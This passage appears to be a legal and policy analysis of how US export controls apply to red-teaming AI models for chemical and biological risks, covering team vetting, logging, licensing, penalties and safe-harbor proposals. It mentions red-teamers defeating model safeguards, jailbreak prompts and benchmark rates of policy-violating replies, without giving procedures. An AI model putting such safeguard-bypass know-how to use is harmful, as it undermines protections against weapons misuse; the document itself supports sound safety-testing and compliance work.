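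The government relied on the Commerce Department's powers to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security and to require licenses where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for using the second power, but says that using it to restrict every foreign person worldwide had no precedent.

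The current text of the EAR better supports the view that remote access to a hosted model is not an export. The EAR define a release as something that reveals technology or source code, and someone who queries a hosted model does not see its weights or source code. Commerce has a broader and less tested power to control emerging technologies, so it could still write a new rule that covers remote access.

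The courts are unlikely to settle the question in this episode. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order while it was in force, but the order's withdrawal on June 30 probably left little for a judge to decide.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips also does not settle whether remote access is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to export certain chips to overseas data centers that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. The rule amends the part of the EAR that defines an export, but the agency's summary describes controls on chips and where they go, with no new definition that would make using a model an export. BIS can limit remote computing by restricting the hardware, without deciding that question.

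For CBRN evaluations, the model's output matters more than the login. The older opinions protect remote access only when it transfers no technology. If a British tester in London asks a model in California about a listed pathogen and receives an unpublished production method, the answer may be controlled technology that the lab has sent to the United Kingdom. The tester would probably need no license under the EAR, because the United Kingdom is an Australia Group member. If the tester then asked about a weaponized strain, the answer could be an unauthorized ITAR export before anyone at the lab had read it.

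## Running a red-team exercise under the ITAR

A lab running a red-team exercise has to decide who may see the model's answers before it knows what they will contain. It can classify an answer key before sharing it, but not a transcript that the model has yet to write. If a foreign person is watching the screen when technical data appears, the lab has made an export before it could review the answer.

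A login alone is probably not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that BIS explained in a 2016 EAR rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release. A release under the ITAR also depends on revealing information. Once the model answers, the tester has received whatever information the answer contains.

### The Law Reform Institute test

Nobody has published a figure for how often models produce technical data. But in the Law Reform Institute's trial, described in Just Security, plain questions were enough to get likely technical data in at least one Munitions List category from all four developers' models.

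That result would be the same whether a model produced technical data in one category or in all of them. The article does not give the number of queries or the share of answers that the expert considered controlled. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid helping readers evade the ITAR, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them involved chemical or biological agents.

A red-team exercise will probably produce more technical data than the institute's test did. The institute tested public models without trying to get around their safeguards, whereas red-teamers try for hours, often on an internal version with weaker safeguards or greater abilities. The institute's staff cite research in which professional red-teamers got past safety defenses more than 70 percent of the time. But labs probably guard biological and chemical topics more closely than most other military subjects,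 so a public model might refuse more of those questions. A lab cannot calculate from this how many controlled answers to expect, but it should plan for at least one.

### Choosing the team

When an American lab tests whether its new model could help someone weaponize a pathogen, the model's answers could fall under Category XIV. The safest team therefore consists entirely of U.S. persons working in the United States. According to CSET, U.S. export controls do not or could not cover activities that take place completely within the country and involve no foreign persons.

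For ITAR purposes, the team is everyone who can read the answers, including the engineer who maintains the logs, the manager who receives automatic alerts and the contractor who can open the project folder. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a law-firm article, states that access matters legally, regardless of how a company classifies its employees. The lab should confirm each person's status before the first session, which is manageable for a team of twenty.

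A foreign virologist can still suggest lines of questioning to such a team. A U.S. person then types the prompts, reads the replies and passes on only the uncontrolled ones. This lets the team use some of the virologist's knowledge, but it is slow and limits the virologist's ability to react to unexpected replies, which is much of a red-teamer's skill.

The lab can also divide the work by subject. A mixed team might test questions about ordinary pathogens, for which the EAR often require no license to Australia Group countries, while a U.S.-person team tests questions about weaponization. The mixed team still needs a rule for when to stop a session, because a model may give information that the tester did not ask for. For example, its answers to questions about growing an ordinary bacterium can include ways of enhancing it.

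### Writing the prompts

A short question usually contains no technical data. The risk is greater when an expert writes knowledge into the prompt. For example, an expert testing whether a model can complete a procedure may write out the earlier steps correctly. If those steps concern a weaponized strain and do not appear in any public-domain source, the prompt may be technical data even before it is sent to the model, and everyone with access to the shared draft is a potential recipient.

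Later prompts in a conversation can be more sensitive than the opening one. Testers often quote the model's previous reply and ask the model to improve it, so the new prompt contains whatever the reply contained. A lab that keeps prompts in an open folder and answers in a restricted one can therefore expose restricted answers through the prompts.

Jailbreak text that only bypasses a model's safeguards is probably not technical data, because it does not describe a defense article. This is true even if the text would be hazardous to publish. Foreign engineers can usually work on the jailbreak once someone has removed the details of the dangerous request.

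A careful lab asks its writers to note a public-domain source beside each factual statement in a prompt. A U.S. person reviews any statement without a source before the prompt goes into a shared folder. The writer can delete an unpublished detail if the test works without it.

### Eliciting the answers

Each reply the model writes is a new document, and its recipients include the tester, anyone watching a shared screen and anyone who can open the log. A careful lab restricts each reply immediately and gives more people access after a review. If the lab leaves replies open until someone notices a problem, a foreign colleague may read the file first.

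Under a stop-and-review rule, testers stop when a reply looks controlled, for example when the model gives specific instructions for modifying an agent in a way that Category XIV might cover. The tester marks the reply and does not copy it or describe it to colleagues. The system restricts the transcript to named reviewers, who are U.S. persons with knowledge of the subject and access to an export lawyer. They compare the reply with the Munitions List, look for a qualifying public source and record their decision. The session then continues, moves to the restricted team or ends.

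Testers need a trigger they can recognize in a few seconds, such as specific steps, quantities or design choices for a listed subject. They should not have to decide whether something is technical data, since that analysis can take an expert hours. A broad trigger will produce false alarms and interrupt the test when the model is revealing the most, which is a drawback if the aim is to find out how much it will reveal. A team of only U.S. persons can mark the reply, continue the test and leave the review for later, because no foreign person is present.

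Once a reply in a mixed session has disclosed controlled data to a foreign tester, stopping the session can only prevent further disclosures. The lab can reduce this risk by having a U.S. person briefly review each reply before the foreign tester sees it. This may still be too risky for the most sensitive subjects, because a hurried reviewer can miss a detail that only a specialist would recognize.

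Automated tests need a different procedure. A model may work through hundreds of tasks overnight with nobody watching, and the results may go straight to a dashboard that staff in several countries can open. The lab should restrict the whole batch until reviewers have cleared it. Software can help them decide which transcripts to read first, but a Just Security article questions whether current automated systems can make the legal determination, which also depends on who receives the information and whether it is already public.

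### Who exports an answer that a model wrote

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" sending an item out of the country. The ITAR do not define the term. A Just Security article concludes that the exporter of a closed model's answer is most plausibly the company that developed the model and gave the user access. The company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use, while the foreign user is the recipient. Neither DDTC nor BIS has confirmed this reading.

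An AI lab is not exempt from the ITAR's controls on technical data just because it doesn't make weapons. The 2012 text of the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls' *ITAR Part 125* applied those controls whether or not the exporter produced defense articles.

The exporter is harder to identify when several companies take part in a test. Suppose the lab gives an American contractor access to an unreleased model, and one of the contractor's testers shows a controlled answer to a British colleague. The contractor looks like the exporter, because it controlled that disclosure. If the lab had given the British colleague a login itself, the lab would look like the exporter. The contract should specify who checks nationality, who may open the transcripts and who reports a mistake. It can also settle which company pays for a violation, but that is unlikely to stop the government from pursuing the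 other company.

Civil liability is strict, so the government does not have to prove that the exporter knew the answer was controlled. According to Just Security, a user's jailbreak does not automatically relieve the developer of liability. The developer's excuse is even weaker in a red-team exercise, because it asked the tester to defeat the safeguards. A criminal conviction requires more, as the *Roth* case showed.

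Strict liability also gives labs a reason to test. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if a public model gives controlled biological information to foreign citizens, the developer or deployer may be responsible for the export. A lab that finds the problem before release can fix it. After a successful red-team exercise, the lab knows what its model can produce and would find it harder to call a later disclosure an innocent mistake, but skipping the test would not protect it from civil penalties.

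### Grading and defense services

Graders add scores, comments and corrections to the transcript. Showing a controlled answer to a foreign grader is an export. If an American expert explains to a foreign person what the model got wrong, the explanation might also be a "defense service" under the ITAR.

Section 120.32 (eCFR, *Defense service*) covers assisting foreign persons, including by training them, in activities such as designing, developing, producing, testing or using defense articles. It also covers giving them technical data and training foreign military forces. The foreign person can be in the United States or abroad. A lab that shows a controlled answer to a foreign colleague therefore provides a defense service as well as making an export.

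Section 124.1, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services*, requires DDTC's approval before anyone provides a defense service, even if "all the information relied upon" is in the public domain. Section 125.1, in the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, places only the public-domain information itself outside the ITAR's controls. An American chemist can therefore send a foreign company a library book about a listed agent without a license, but she needs approval to advise the company on using the book to make the agent.

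A model is not a foreign person, so an American who corrects its answers while working only with other U.S. persons does not provide a defense service. The corrections can be a defense service if they go to a foreign colleague, a foreign government tester or a foreign lab that owns the model.

Lawyers could argue that an expert's corrections to a model's answers count as a defense service, because the definition is broad and has no exception for safety work. If an expert writes that one step would fail and explains what would work, the reader has received practical advice on making the weapon. In a July 2024 Federal Register notice, the State Department proposed describing assistance as "including training or consulting" and called this a clarification of existing controls. It also said that the definition covers giving foreign persons the means to conduct their own training. A set of corrected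 answers could provide those means.

The main argument that an evaluation is not a defense service is that the assistance must concern the development, production or use of a defense article, and an expert who measures a model is not making one. In CSET's example of a defense service involving AI, an American uses an AI system to help a foreign person develop a better weapons system, which is very different from scoring a test. The word "consulting" was still absent from the definition in June 2026, almost two years after the proposal to add it. Brown University's *Defense Services*, a guide for faculty, describes defense services as training for foreign military units, which evaluators do not normally provide. But a university's summary cannot narrow the regulation, which also covers help to civilians.

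Telling a British colleague only that an answer earned two points out of five is very unlikely to count as a defense service, because it does not help anyone make a weapon. If a written correction contains unpublished technical data, the lab needs authorization to show it to a foreign person, whether or not the correction is also a defense service. The law is least clear for a correction that uses only published sources but explains to a foreign reader how to combine them.

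A careful lab has U.S. persons write such corrections and stores them separately from the scores. Foreign colleagues receive the scores and a general description of the weakness, such as "the model misunderstood the experiment". If they need to discuss how to correct the answer, the lab should ask DDTC first.

### Reporting the results

A report on the exercise can contain technical data if the writer quotes a model's reply, adds a screenshot or attaches the transcript. The report then goes to managers, product teams and perhaps the public. Removing the agent's name may not be enough, because an expert could still identify it from the remaining steps.

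The lab can write an open report from the start instead of redacting a complete one later. The open report gives the method, the scores and general findings, for example that the model gave accurate help with planning but not with laboratory work. A restricted annex holds the supporting transcripts and the experts' comments. A U.S. person who knows the subject should check the open report, because a compliance officer without that knowledge may not recognize a revealing phrase.

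Meetings also need to keep open and restricted material separate. JD Supra's article lists design discussions on video calls as one way controlled information can reach foreign employees. A presenter who prepared only open slides may still reveal a restricted answer when someone asks what the model wrote. Automatic recording and note-taking tools can then send that answer to people who missed the meeting. For a discussion of the annex, the organizer should check the invitation list, turn off those tools and keep any notes in restricted storage.

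### Fixing the safeguards

After the exercise, engineers try to stop the model from giving similar answers. They often want the full transcript to reproduce the failure, and they may add it to a filter's training data. Either step could expose technical data to foreign engineers, data labelers or a vendor. According to JD Supra's article, training data may be ITAR technical data, depending on the information it contains, not the file type.

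Many people who could repair the model may be foreign nationals. Discussing the order to Anthropic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that a control on model weights could exclude researchers needed to fix the flaw. Restricting a transcript excludes fewer people from less of the work, but it can still exclude the engineer who knows the safeguard best.

Engineers can sometimes fix a jailbreak without seeing the dangerous answer. The lab can replace the original request with a harmless one and, if the jailbreak still works, give them that version to work from. This won't help when the failure depends on the biology, such as when a filter recognizes common terms but misses an expert's description of the same activity. A small U.S.-person team would then have to train and test the filter on the real transcripts, while foreign engineers maintain the rest of the system.

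The filter may need a review before the lab shares it. A program that returns only "allow" or "block" gives users no procedure, but its files may include examples or search terms copied from restricted transcripts. After the repair, the lab has to repeat the test and restrict the new answers in the same way as the old ones.

### U.S. persons and support for weapons work

Section 744.6 of the EAR applies even to an all-U.S. team, because it restricts what U.S. persons do as well as what they send abroad. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* prohibits them from supporting the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a BIS license. For nuclear explosive devices, the prohibition covers only work in or by countries outside a specified list. Section 744.6 does not apply where another agency already requires a license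 or prohibits the activity, so a defense service that needs DDTC's approval does not also need a BIS license.

"Support" includes any contract, service or employment that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the weapons work. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) used narrower wording, covering work that a person knew would "directly assist" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons*, a note by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, dates the expansion to March 2021. No license exceptions apply to this prohibition. CSET explains that it can apply even if the underlying material is published or open source, because BIS controls the person's activity, not the information.

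Good-faith testing should fall outside section 744.6 because it supports no weapons program. The tester asks a model for a dangerous answer to prevent other people from getting one, and knows of nobody who will use the answer to make a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly distinguish testing an AI system from developing a biological weapon. Purpose matters more here than in ITAR classification because the prohibition depends on what the person knows about the end use. A written test plan that explains the aim, recipients and limits of the work would be useful evidence.

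Testers still have reasons to worry. On a very literal reading, a tester who gets a model to design a weapon has helped with a design, and "may assist" is a low threshold. Under the EAR, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowledge, so leaked transcripts could lead to a dispute over what the lab should have expected. Bloomfield and colleagues note that researchers might fear prison, and they ask BIS to confirm in writing that genuine biosecurity evaluations do not need a license under this section.

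BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shows that the agency applies the rule to AI work. It warns U.S. persons that they may need a license to support AI training for companies headquartered in China and certain other countries if they know that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement does not mention safety testing, but its examples involve a known harmful use, which fits the view that the rule is not aimed at good-faith evaluators.

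Applying for a license would be an odd way to resolve the legal doubt, because the lab would be asking for permission to support weapons work that it says it isn't doing. BIS also denies applications if the support would make a material contribution to a chemical or biological weapon. Written guidance would suit evaluators better. Without it, the risk of prosecution for a well-documented test seems small, but an individual researcher may reasonably be less willing than the company to take that risk.

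### The technology control plan

A technology control plan sets out who may use controlled information, where they may keep it and how the organization checks compliance. Universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already use such plans. A Just Security article recommends them for AI labs, with components including logs of internal model use, personnel screening, digital and physical security, employee training and regular audits. A plan helps a lab avoid an export or stay within an existing authorization, but it does not itself authorize an export.

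Most such plans protect information the organization already knows it has. A plan for red-teaming also has to cover text a model has not written yet. It should state who may receive unreviewed replies, where those replies are stored and who can release them. The logs need the same protection as the transcripts because they contain the same replies. Each log entry should record the prompt, the reply, the model version, the time and the account, and a separate log should record everyone who later opens the file.

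Auditors can then compare the records with the plan. Some failures are easy to find if the lab knows where to look:

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A foreign person can open restricted files | The access list includes an account with no record of U.S.-person status |
| A tester ignores the stop rule in a mixed session | The log contains new prompts after the marked reply and before the reviewer's decision |
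| Someone copies an answer into a chat or slide | A search finds distinctive phrases from the transcript outside restricted storage |
| Logging breaks during an automated test | The model processed more requests than the lab has saved |
| Reviewers apply the rules inconsistently | Two reviewers classify the same sample of replies differently |

An exercise with no marked replies also needs review. The model may have refused every dangerous request, or the testers may have had an unclear rule or felt pressure to finish. An auditor can find out by rereading a sample of the transcripts. Spoken disclosures are harder to detect, because a tester who describes an answer at lunch leaves no log entry. The main protections are training and a simple way to report mistakes, which people will use only if an honest report does not end their careers.

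## Getting government authorization

A technology control plan keeps controlled information away from foreign persons, but sometimes the best person to read a transcript is a foreign expert. The lab can share a file subject to the EAR without authorization if no license is required for the expert's country. Otherwise it needs authorization, and one evaluation may need several. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that different foreign participants may need approvals from different agencies, which have their own criteria and processing times.

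Most labs will choose among four routes:

| Route | What the lab must name | What it permits | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS license | The technology and its ECCN, the recipient and the intended use | Release of that technology to that recipient, normally for four years | About two months |
| License Exception GOV (EAR) | Nothing in advance, but the lab keeps records showing that it qualifies | Release to certain foreign government bodies for official use | None |
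| DDTC license | The technical data, the foreign person and the intended use | Export of that data to that person, normally for up to four years | A month or more |
| Technical assistance agreement (ITAR) | Every party and country, the data, the services and the duration | Continuing exchange of data and defense services, often for several years | A month or more |

### Licenses and exceptions under the EAR

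A lab applies to BIS online for a license. If the recipient is a foreign employee in the United States, BIS also expects a résumé, immigration details and an explanation of how the lab will keep the employee from seeing anything the license does not cover. BIS can attach conditions to its approval.

BIS has nine days to review a new application and may then refer it to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the application goes to a committee of officials and, if necessary, to a more senior one. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The count pauses in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

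The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 in fiscal year 2023. In July 2026 the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee linked the delays to the Commerce Department's loss of about a fifth of its staff.

More than half of the firms in the CSIS survey reported much longer waits, averaging over 180 days, and some described particularly long delays for deemed exports. But only 31 firms gave substantive answers, about two-thirds of them were in the semiconductor industry, and firms with bad experiences had more reason to respond. Chip licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls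 Inside Commerce Department* (2026). For a single virologist from a friendly country outside the Australia Group, two to three months is probably more realistic than six, though officials may look closely at any request that involves producing a toxin.

A lab that applies for a BIS license on the first day of a four-week test will probably still be waiting for it when the test ends. A license is more useful for an expert the lab already knows it will need. Bloomfield and colleagues note that BIS can issue multiyear authorizations, which let a lab make repeated disclosures to the same foreign parties without a new license each time. Because the license describes the technology and not the AI model, it should also cover tests of later models on the same subject.

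A lab that needs a license quickly may be able to have its application reviewed sooner. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety* (2026) describes a BIS procedure for exports urgently needed to protect national security or the safety of life and property. The applicant adds a short justification to the application and emails it to BIS. A lab could argue that testing for biological weapons risks protects life, but urgency would be harder to prove if the lab had chosen the model's release date itself. The procedure may have been temporary, so the lab should confirm that BIS still offers it.

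License Exception GOV involves no wait because the lab decides for itself whether it qualifies. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the exception as covering foreign ministries, agencies and international organizations that work with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefense. The recipient must use the technology for official, not commercial, purposes. GOV is most useful for sharing with a government body outside the Australia Group, since officials in member countries such as Britain and Canada can often receive the same file without a license. It does not cover a freelance virologist or the lab's own foreign employees. A lab would also have a weak case for using GOV if the foreign agency's only role was to help it prepare a commercial product for release.

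### Licenses and agreements under the ITAR

A company normally has to register with DDTC before it can apply for an ITAR authorization, even if it has never made a weapon. A lab that expects to need an authorization should register well before its first test.

A DDTC license suits a lab that wants to show technical data to one foreign person, such as a Canadian employee. The application describes the employee's job, nationalities and access to the data. A technical assistance agreement is better for continuing work with a foreign organization. For example, American experts might be providing a defense service if they discuss with a British evaluator how to correct a model's answers. The agreement can authorize both the service and the sharing of technical data. The lab drafts the agreement with the clauses required by the ITAR. DDTC reviews it and often adds conditions, and the parties sign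 it before the work starts.

Both applications require the lab to describe the technical data, which is difficult before the model has written the transcript. The lab can describe the subject, the kinds of answers it expects and the most sensitive level of detail it wants to share. A description that is too narrow may not cover every answer the model produces, while one that is too broad may lead DDTC to refuse or add conditions that make the test impractical. A U.S. person still has to check each reply against the authorization before the foreign expert sees it.

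Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that an initial DDTC authorization can take a month or more. A 2008 presidential directive set a general limit of 60 days, with exceptions for national security. DDTC averages 16.6 days for British and Australian requests, so it can probably decide in time for a short test, but a request about weaponized pathogens from a company that has never held an ITAR license is likely to take longer. Like BIS, DDTC can approve transfers to named foreign parties for several years, so a lab can use one approval for a series of tests.

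### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

Under both the EAR and the ITAR, a lab that willfully shares data without a required authorization can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil maximum per violation is about $375,000 under the EAR and more than $1.2 million under the ITAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Labs don't sell answer keys, so the fixed amounts would usually apply. But the government can count each disclosure separately, so a lab that showed ten files to two foreign colleagues might face 20 alleged violations.

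Actual penalties are often much lower. BIS completed 53 administrative cases in fiscal year 2025, with civil penalties totaling about $108 million. Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design tools to restricted parties in China, accounted for $95 million of that, so the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. BIS also sent 455 warning letters, which carry no fine. However, enforcement is getting tougher, and BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties together rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

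The agency's list of criminal cases includes a man who received five years of probation in a case about toxins and chemicals sent to China. A woman received 15 months in prison in a case about sharing Air Force technical data with a foreign national. Neither case resembles a safety test that went wrong, and the woman's prison sentence came after a court had also convicted her of fraud and money laundering.

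If a lab reports its own violation, DDTC or BIS may reduce the penalty. The report counts as voluntary only if it arrives before the government learns of the violation another way. For an ITAR violation, the lab should notify DDTC immediately and then generally has 60 days to send a full account. BIS allows 180 days for the full account of a significant violation. Either account must explain who saw the information, how the violation happened and what has changed since. The access logs from a red-team exercise can supply much of this.

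The ITAR require a lab to report when technical data goes to China or another prohibited destination. This could apply to a disclosure inside a California office, because the ITAR count every citizenship the recipient has ever held. Even when reporting is optional, BIS treats deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty. A voluntary report does not guarantee leniency, and it gives the government a written account of the lab's mistake. But if the violation is serious and the lab's logs record it, staying silent is usually riskier.

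### A test that depends on one foreign expert

Suppose a lab has four weeks to test a model, and the person best able to judge its answers about enhancing a pathogen is a Canadian virologist. Some answers will probably be ITAR technical data, so the lab needs DDTC's authorization before she can read them. The lab can wait for authorization, leave her out, or narrow the test.

Waiting for DDTC to decide on the application gives the lab the most reliable result but may delay the model's release by a month or more while competitors go ahead. In the meantime, the rest of the team can finish testing the other subjects.

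Leaving a foreign expert out of the grading keeps the evaluation on schedule, and it does little harm if an American with similar knowledge can take her place. If nobody can, the lab may misread the results. A less expert grader might mark a dangerous answer as wrong because it differs from the textbook, making the model look safer than it is.

The lab could instead have the virologist work only on unmodified pathogens and have a team of U.S. persons test the questions about enhancement. The lab would still have her judgment on much of the biology, but not on the most dangerous part, and its report should state that gap plainly.

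The best choice is usually to narrow the test and apply for authorization at the same time. If the model does poorly even on the ordinary biology, the lab has some reason to think the part left out of the test matters less. If the model performs like an expert on the ordinary biology, the lab should delay the release until the virologist can read the remaining answers. The same applies to an EAR file and an expert from outside the Australia Group, although the wait for BIS may be longer.

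### OpenAI's request

OpenAI wants the government to remove the need for this choice. In the company's October 2025 letter to the White House, Lehane asked the government either to issue general authorizations for exports and deemed exports for safety work on CBRN and "other sensitive domains", or to confirm that labs don't need them. Lehane wrote that this would let companies test with "vetted personnel" and avoid a lengthy licensing process.

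With a general authorization, the agencies would treat the information as controlled but let labs export it under set conditions. A confirmation would instead mean that the existing rules already allow the transfer. A confirmation is plausible for scores and general findings. It would be hard to reconcile with those rules if the transfer included an unpublished answer key about a weaponized strain, because both regimes classify information by its content and not by the reason for sharing it.

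Lehane did not say who would vet the personnel or how, and he proposed no limits by country, no record-keeping and no audits. He was more careful when he asked the Justice Department, in the same letter, to give companies immunity for legitimate child-safety red-teaming. He limited that request to work done under "strict containment" and with protocols that the department or a similarly reputable body had cleared. OpenAI could have offered similar conditions for CBRN tests, where a leak might do even more harm.

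### The safe-harbor proposal

Bloomfield and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in December 2025, in an article that accompanies a longer white paper on the legal issues. They want BIS and DDTC to start by issuing guidance in which the agencies state that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve national security, explain which licenses labs should use, and promise to answer evaluation requests by a fixed deadline. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the guidance to include the confirmation from BIS about the rule on supporting weapons work.

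The agencies would then create a safe harbor, consisting of a new EAR license exception and a matching ITAR exemption. Approved organizations could share evaluation data with foreign specialists without applying each time. The article suggests possible conditions:

- The foreign specialists come from specified low-risk countries.
- The organization has biosecurity protocols and screens its personnel.
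- It keeps its evaluation records for the government to review.
- It undergoes periodic audits.

Labs can already send certain biological technology to Australia Group countries without a license, so the EAR exception would add little unless its list of low-risk countries included countries outside that group. The ITAR exemption would make a much bigger difference, because the current exemptions for close allies exclude biological agents. But it would also let labs share the most dangerous information, including methods for weaponizing a pathogen. A cautious version could let approved specialists read the transcripts on the lab's own systems in the United States but not take copies away.

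Bloomfield and colleagues also want the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear evaluations, which labs usually run at the same time. BIS and DDTC could do this for information they control, but they could not exempt Restricted Data or civil nuclear technology covered by Part 810. The labs would need the Energy Department to act on those, and some changes to Restricted Data rules would also require Congress to act.

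### The case against a broad exemption

A company could abuse a broad exemption by describing ordinary product research as safety testing. The two can look alike because evaluators and engineers building a biology product both try to get the best possible performance from a model. Requiring an approved test plan and audits would make this abuse harder. But an audit would take place after a foreign specialist had already learned a method, so the government would have to rely mainly on checking people before they get access.

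Those checks could be weak, especially if labs chose who performed them. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) criticize a California bill for a similar problem. The bill would give developers some protection from injury lawsuits if a private organization had certified them, and they warn that developers would look for the certifier with the easiest requirements. They propose that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write biosecurity standards and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology accredit the outside evaluators.

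The export agencies could borrow this idea by limiting a safe harbor to accredited evaluators. Accreditation would help show that an organization is competent, but it would not reveal that one employee was passing files to a foreign government, so the agencies would still need to screen individuals. A list of low-risk countries has a similar weakness, because a recipient in one country can forward an answer key to another. This is a risk even for hardware, which is much harder to forward. In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

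Liability gives labs an incentive to test, and critics can also argue that an exemption would weaken that incentive. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep it, but they reply that labs can respond to it only if the law lets them test properly.

That reply is convincing if the exemption covers only the exchange of evaluation data. A lab that skipped its tests would still be liable for what its released model disclosed, and testing would become cheaper. The critics would be right if the exemption also covered the public model's answers or treated a completed test as a defense to later violations. Writers from the Law Reform Institute argue in Just Security for some flexibility on public answers too, because no filter can stop every controlled answer. They would keep the strictest expectations for the most sensitive technologies, which should include biological weapons.

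Faster licensing could solve part of the problem without any exemption. If BIS and DDTC answered evaluation requests within two weeks and made more use of multiyear approvals, labs could clear their regular experts in advance and the government would still check each one. This would not help much when a lab unexpectedly needed a new specialist to assess a surprising answer. A narrow exemption could be justified for those cases, but the agencies should start with guidance and fast review, which carry less risk and would show how often labs still needed an exemption.

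### Government action by December 2026

As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have adopted these proposals, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill to create the safe harbor. In April 2026, House members of both parties introduced a bill that would order an audit of BIS's reviews and require the agency to make licensing decisions within 90 days, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The bill concerns export licensing in general, and 90 days would still be too long for a test that lasts a few weeks.

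The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also been issuing fewer rules. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes the agency as relatively inactive and less publicly engaged than usual from January 2025 to June 2026, though the law firm saw signs that BIS would do more in the second half of 2026. The summary of the agency's November rule on advanced chips does not mention safety testing.

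The White House has created a way for labs to share models with the U.S. government, but not with foreign experts. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up voluntary reviews of up to 30 days before a model's release, focused on cybersecurity and other national security concerns, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

The Commerce Department can act quickly, as when it partly relaxed its June 2026 order to Anthropic after two weeks. But a lab with a routine request to authorize one foreign grader is unlikely to get the same attention.

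## Testing only with uncontrolled information

A lab that cannot wait for an export authorization can leave controlled information out of the test's prompts and answer key and ask about closely related knowledge instead. This test does not need an authorization, so colleagues of any nationality can write the questions and see the scores. But the lab no longer tests directly for the knowledge that worries it most, and has to infer from the model's other answers whether the model has it.

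### What a lab gains

A lab that tests only with uncontrolled information does not have to wait for a license, and its whole team can work on the test. The Canadian virologist who could not read the ITAR answer key can write questions, check the answers and discuss them in an open meeting. The lab can publish the questions as well as the scores, so other labs can repeat the test on their own models. If someone leaks the file, it gives little help to a person trying to make a weapon.

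A model can give a controlled answer to an uncontrolled question, so the format of the test matters too. In a multiple-choice test, the model's answer can be a single letter, which reveals no procedure. But many current models write out their reasoning before they choose, and a lab that saves this text has to review it for controlled information.

The risk is greater when the model answers freely. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a public set of 3,000 requests for dangerous help in six scientific fields. Because the prompts are requests, most of the hazard is in the replies. DeepSeek-R1 gave policy-violating replies to 84.9 percent of the prompts and GPT-4.1 to 50.3 percent. Both models are now old, and a reply can break a safety policy without containing controlled information. Still, a lab that runs a model on a public set like this should restrict access to the replies until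 someone has reviewed them.

### The legal reason and the safety reason

Labs leave material out of a test either because the law restricts who may see it or because it could help an attacker, and these reasons exclude different material. A lawyer can leave in a dangerous method that a journal has already published, since it is usually uncontrolled, but a biosecurity expert would take it out. The expert might leave in an unpublished tip for growing a listed organism because it seems trivial, though the tip could be controlled technology.

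OpenAI has given export controls as the legal reason for testing only with uncontrolled information. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Lehane listed them among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in the company's letter to the White House.

Amazon gives the safety reason in its Nova Premier report, which explains that filtering a public benchmark for sensitive information lets the benchmark measure danger "without itself becoming a source of harmful information". That passage does not mention export law. Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, also gives a safety reason in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The experts who wrote the scoring rubric for one of the company's biology tests left out several key items so that the rubric would not become an information hazard.

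Academic evaluators use the same reasoning. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models disclose dangerous biomedical information, has a public part and a restricted part. The public part includes the scoring rubric, the analysis code, the overall results and descriptions of 24 scenarios, with placeholders for sensitive names and procedural details. The developers split the test this way to limit operational detail, so a lab that receives the restricted part still has to classify it under export law.

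These statements do not fully explain anyone's motives, and Amazon and Reflection may have had legal advice that they did not publish. But when a dataset's makers describe it as free of hazardous information, a lab should not assume that an export lawyer has reviewed it.

### How a consortium built and cleared WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, went through both kinds of review. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Of these, 1,273 concern biology, 408 concern chemistry, and the rest concern cybersecurity. None cover radiological or nuclear topics. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $55 a question, and other labs can use it without spending that money again.

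Academics and technical consultants first wrote threat models. They then wrote questions about knowledge that an attacker might need, while avoiding the most hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues used three kinds of proxy question:

- A precursor question tests knowledge that someone would normally acquire before the hazardous knowledge.
- A neighbor question comes from the same topic but falls on the less dangerous side of it.
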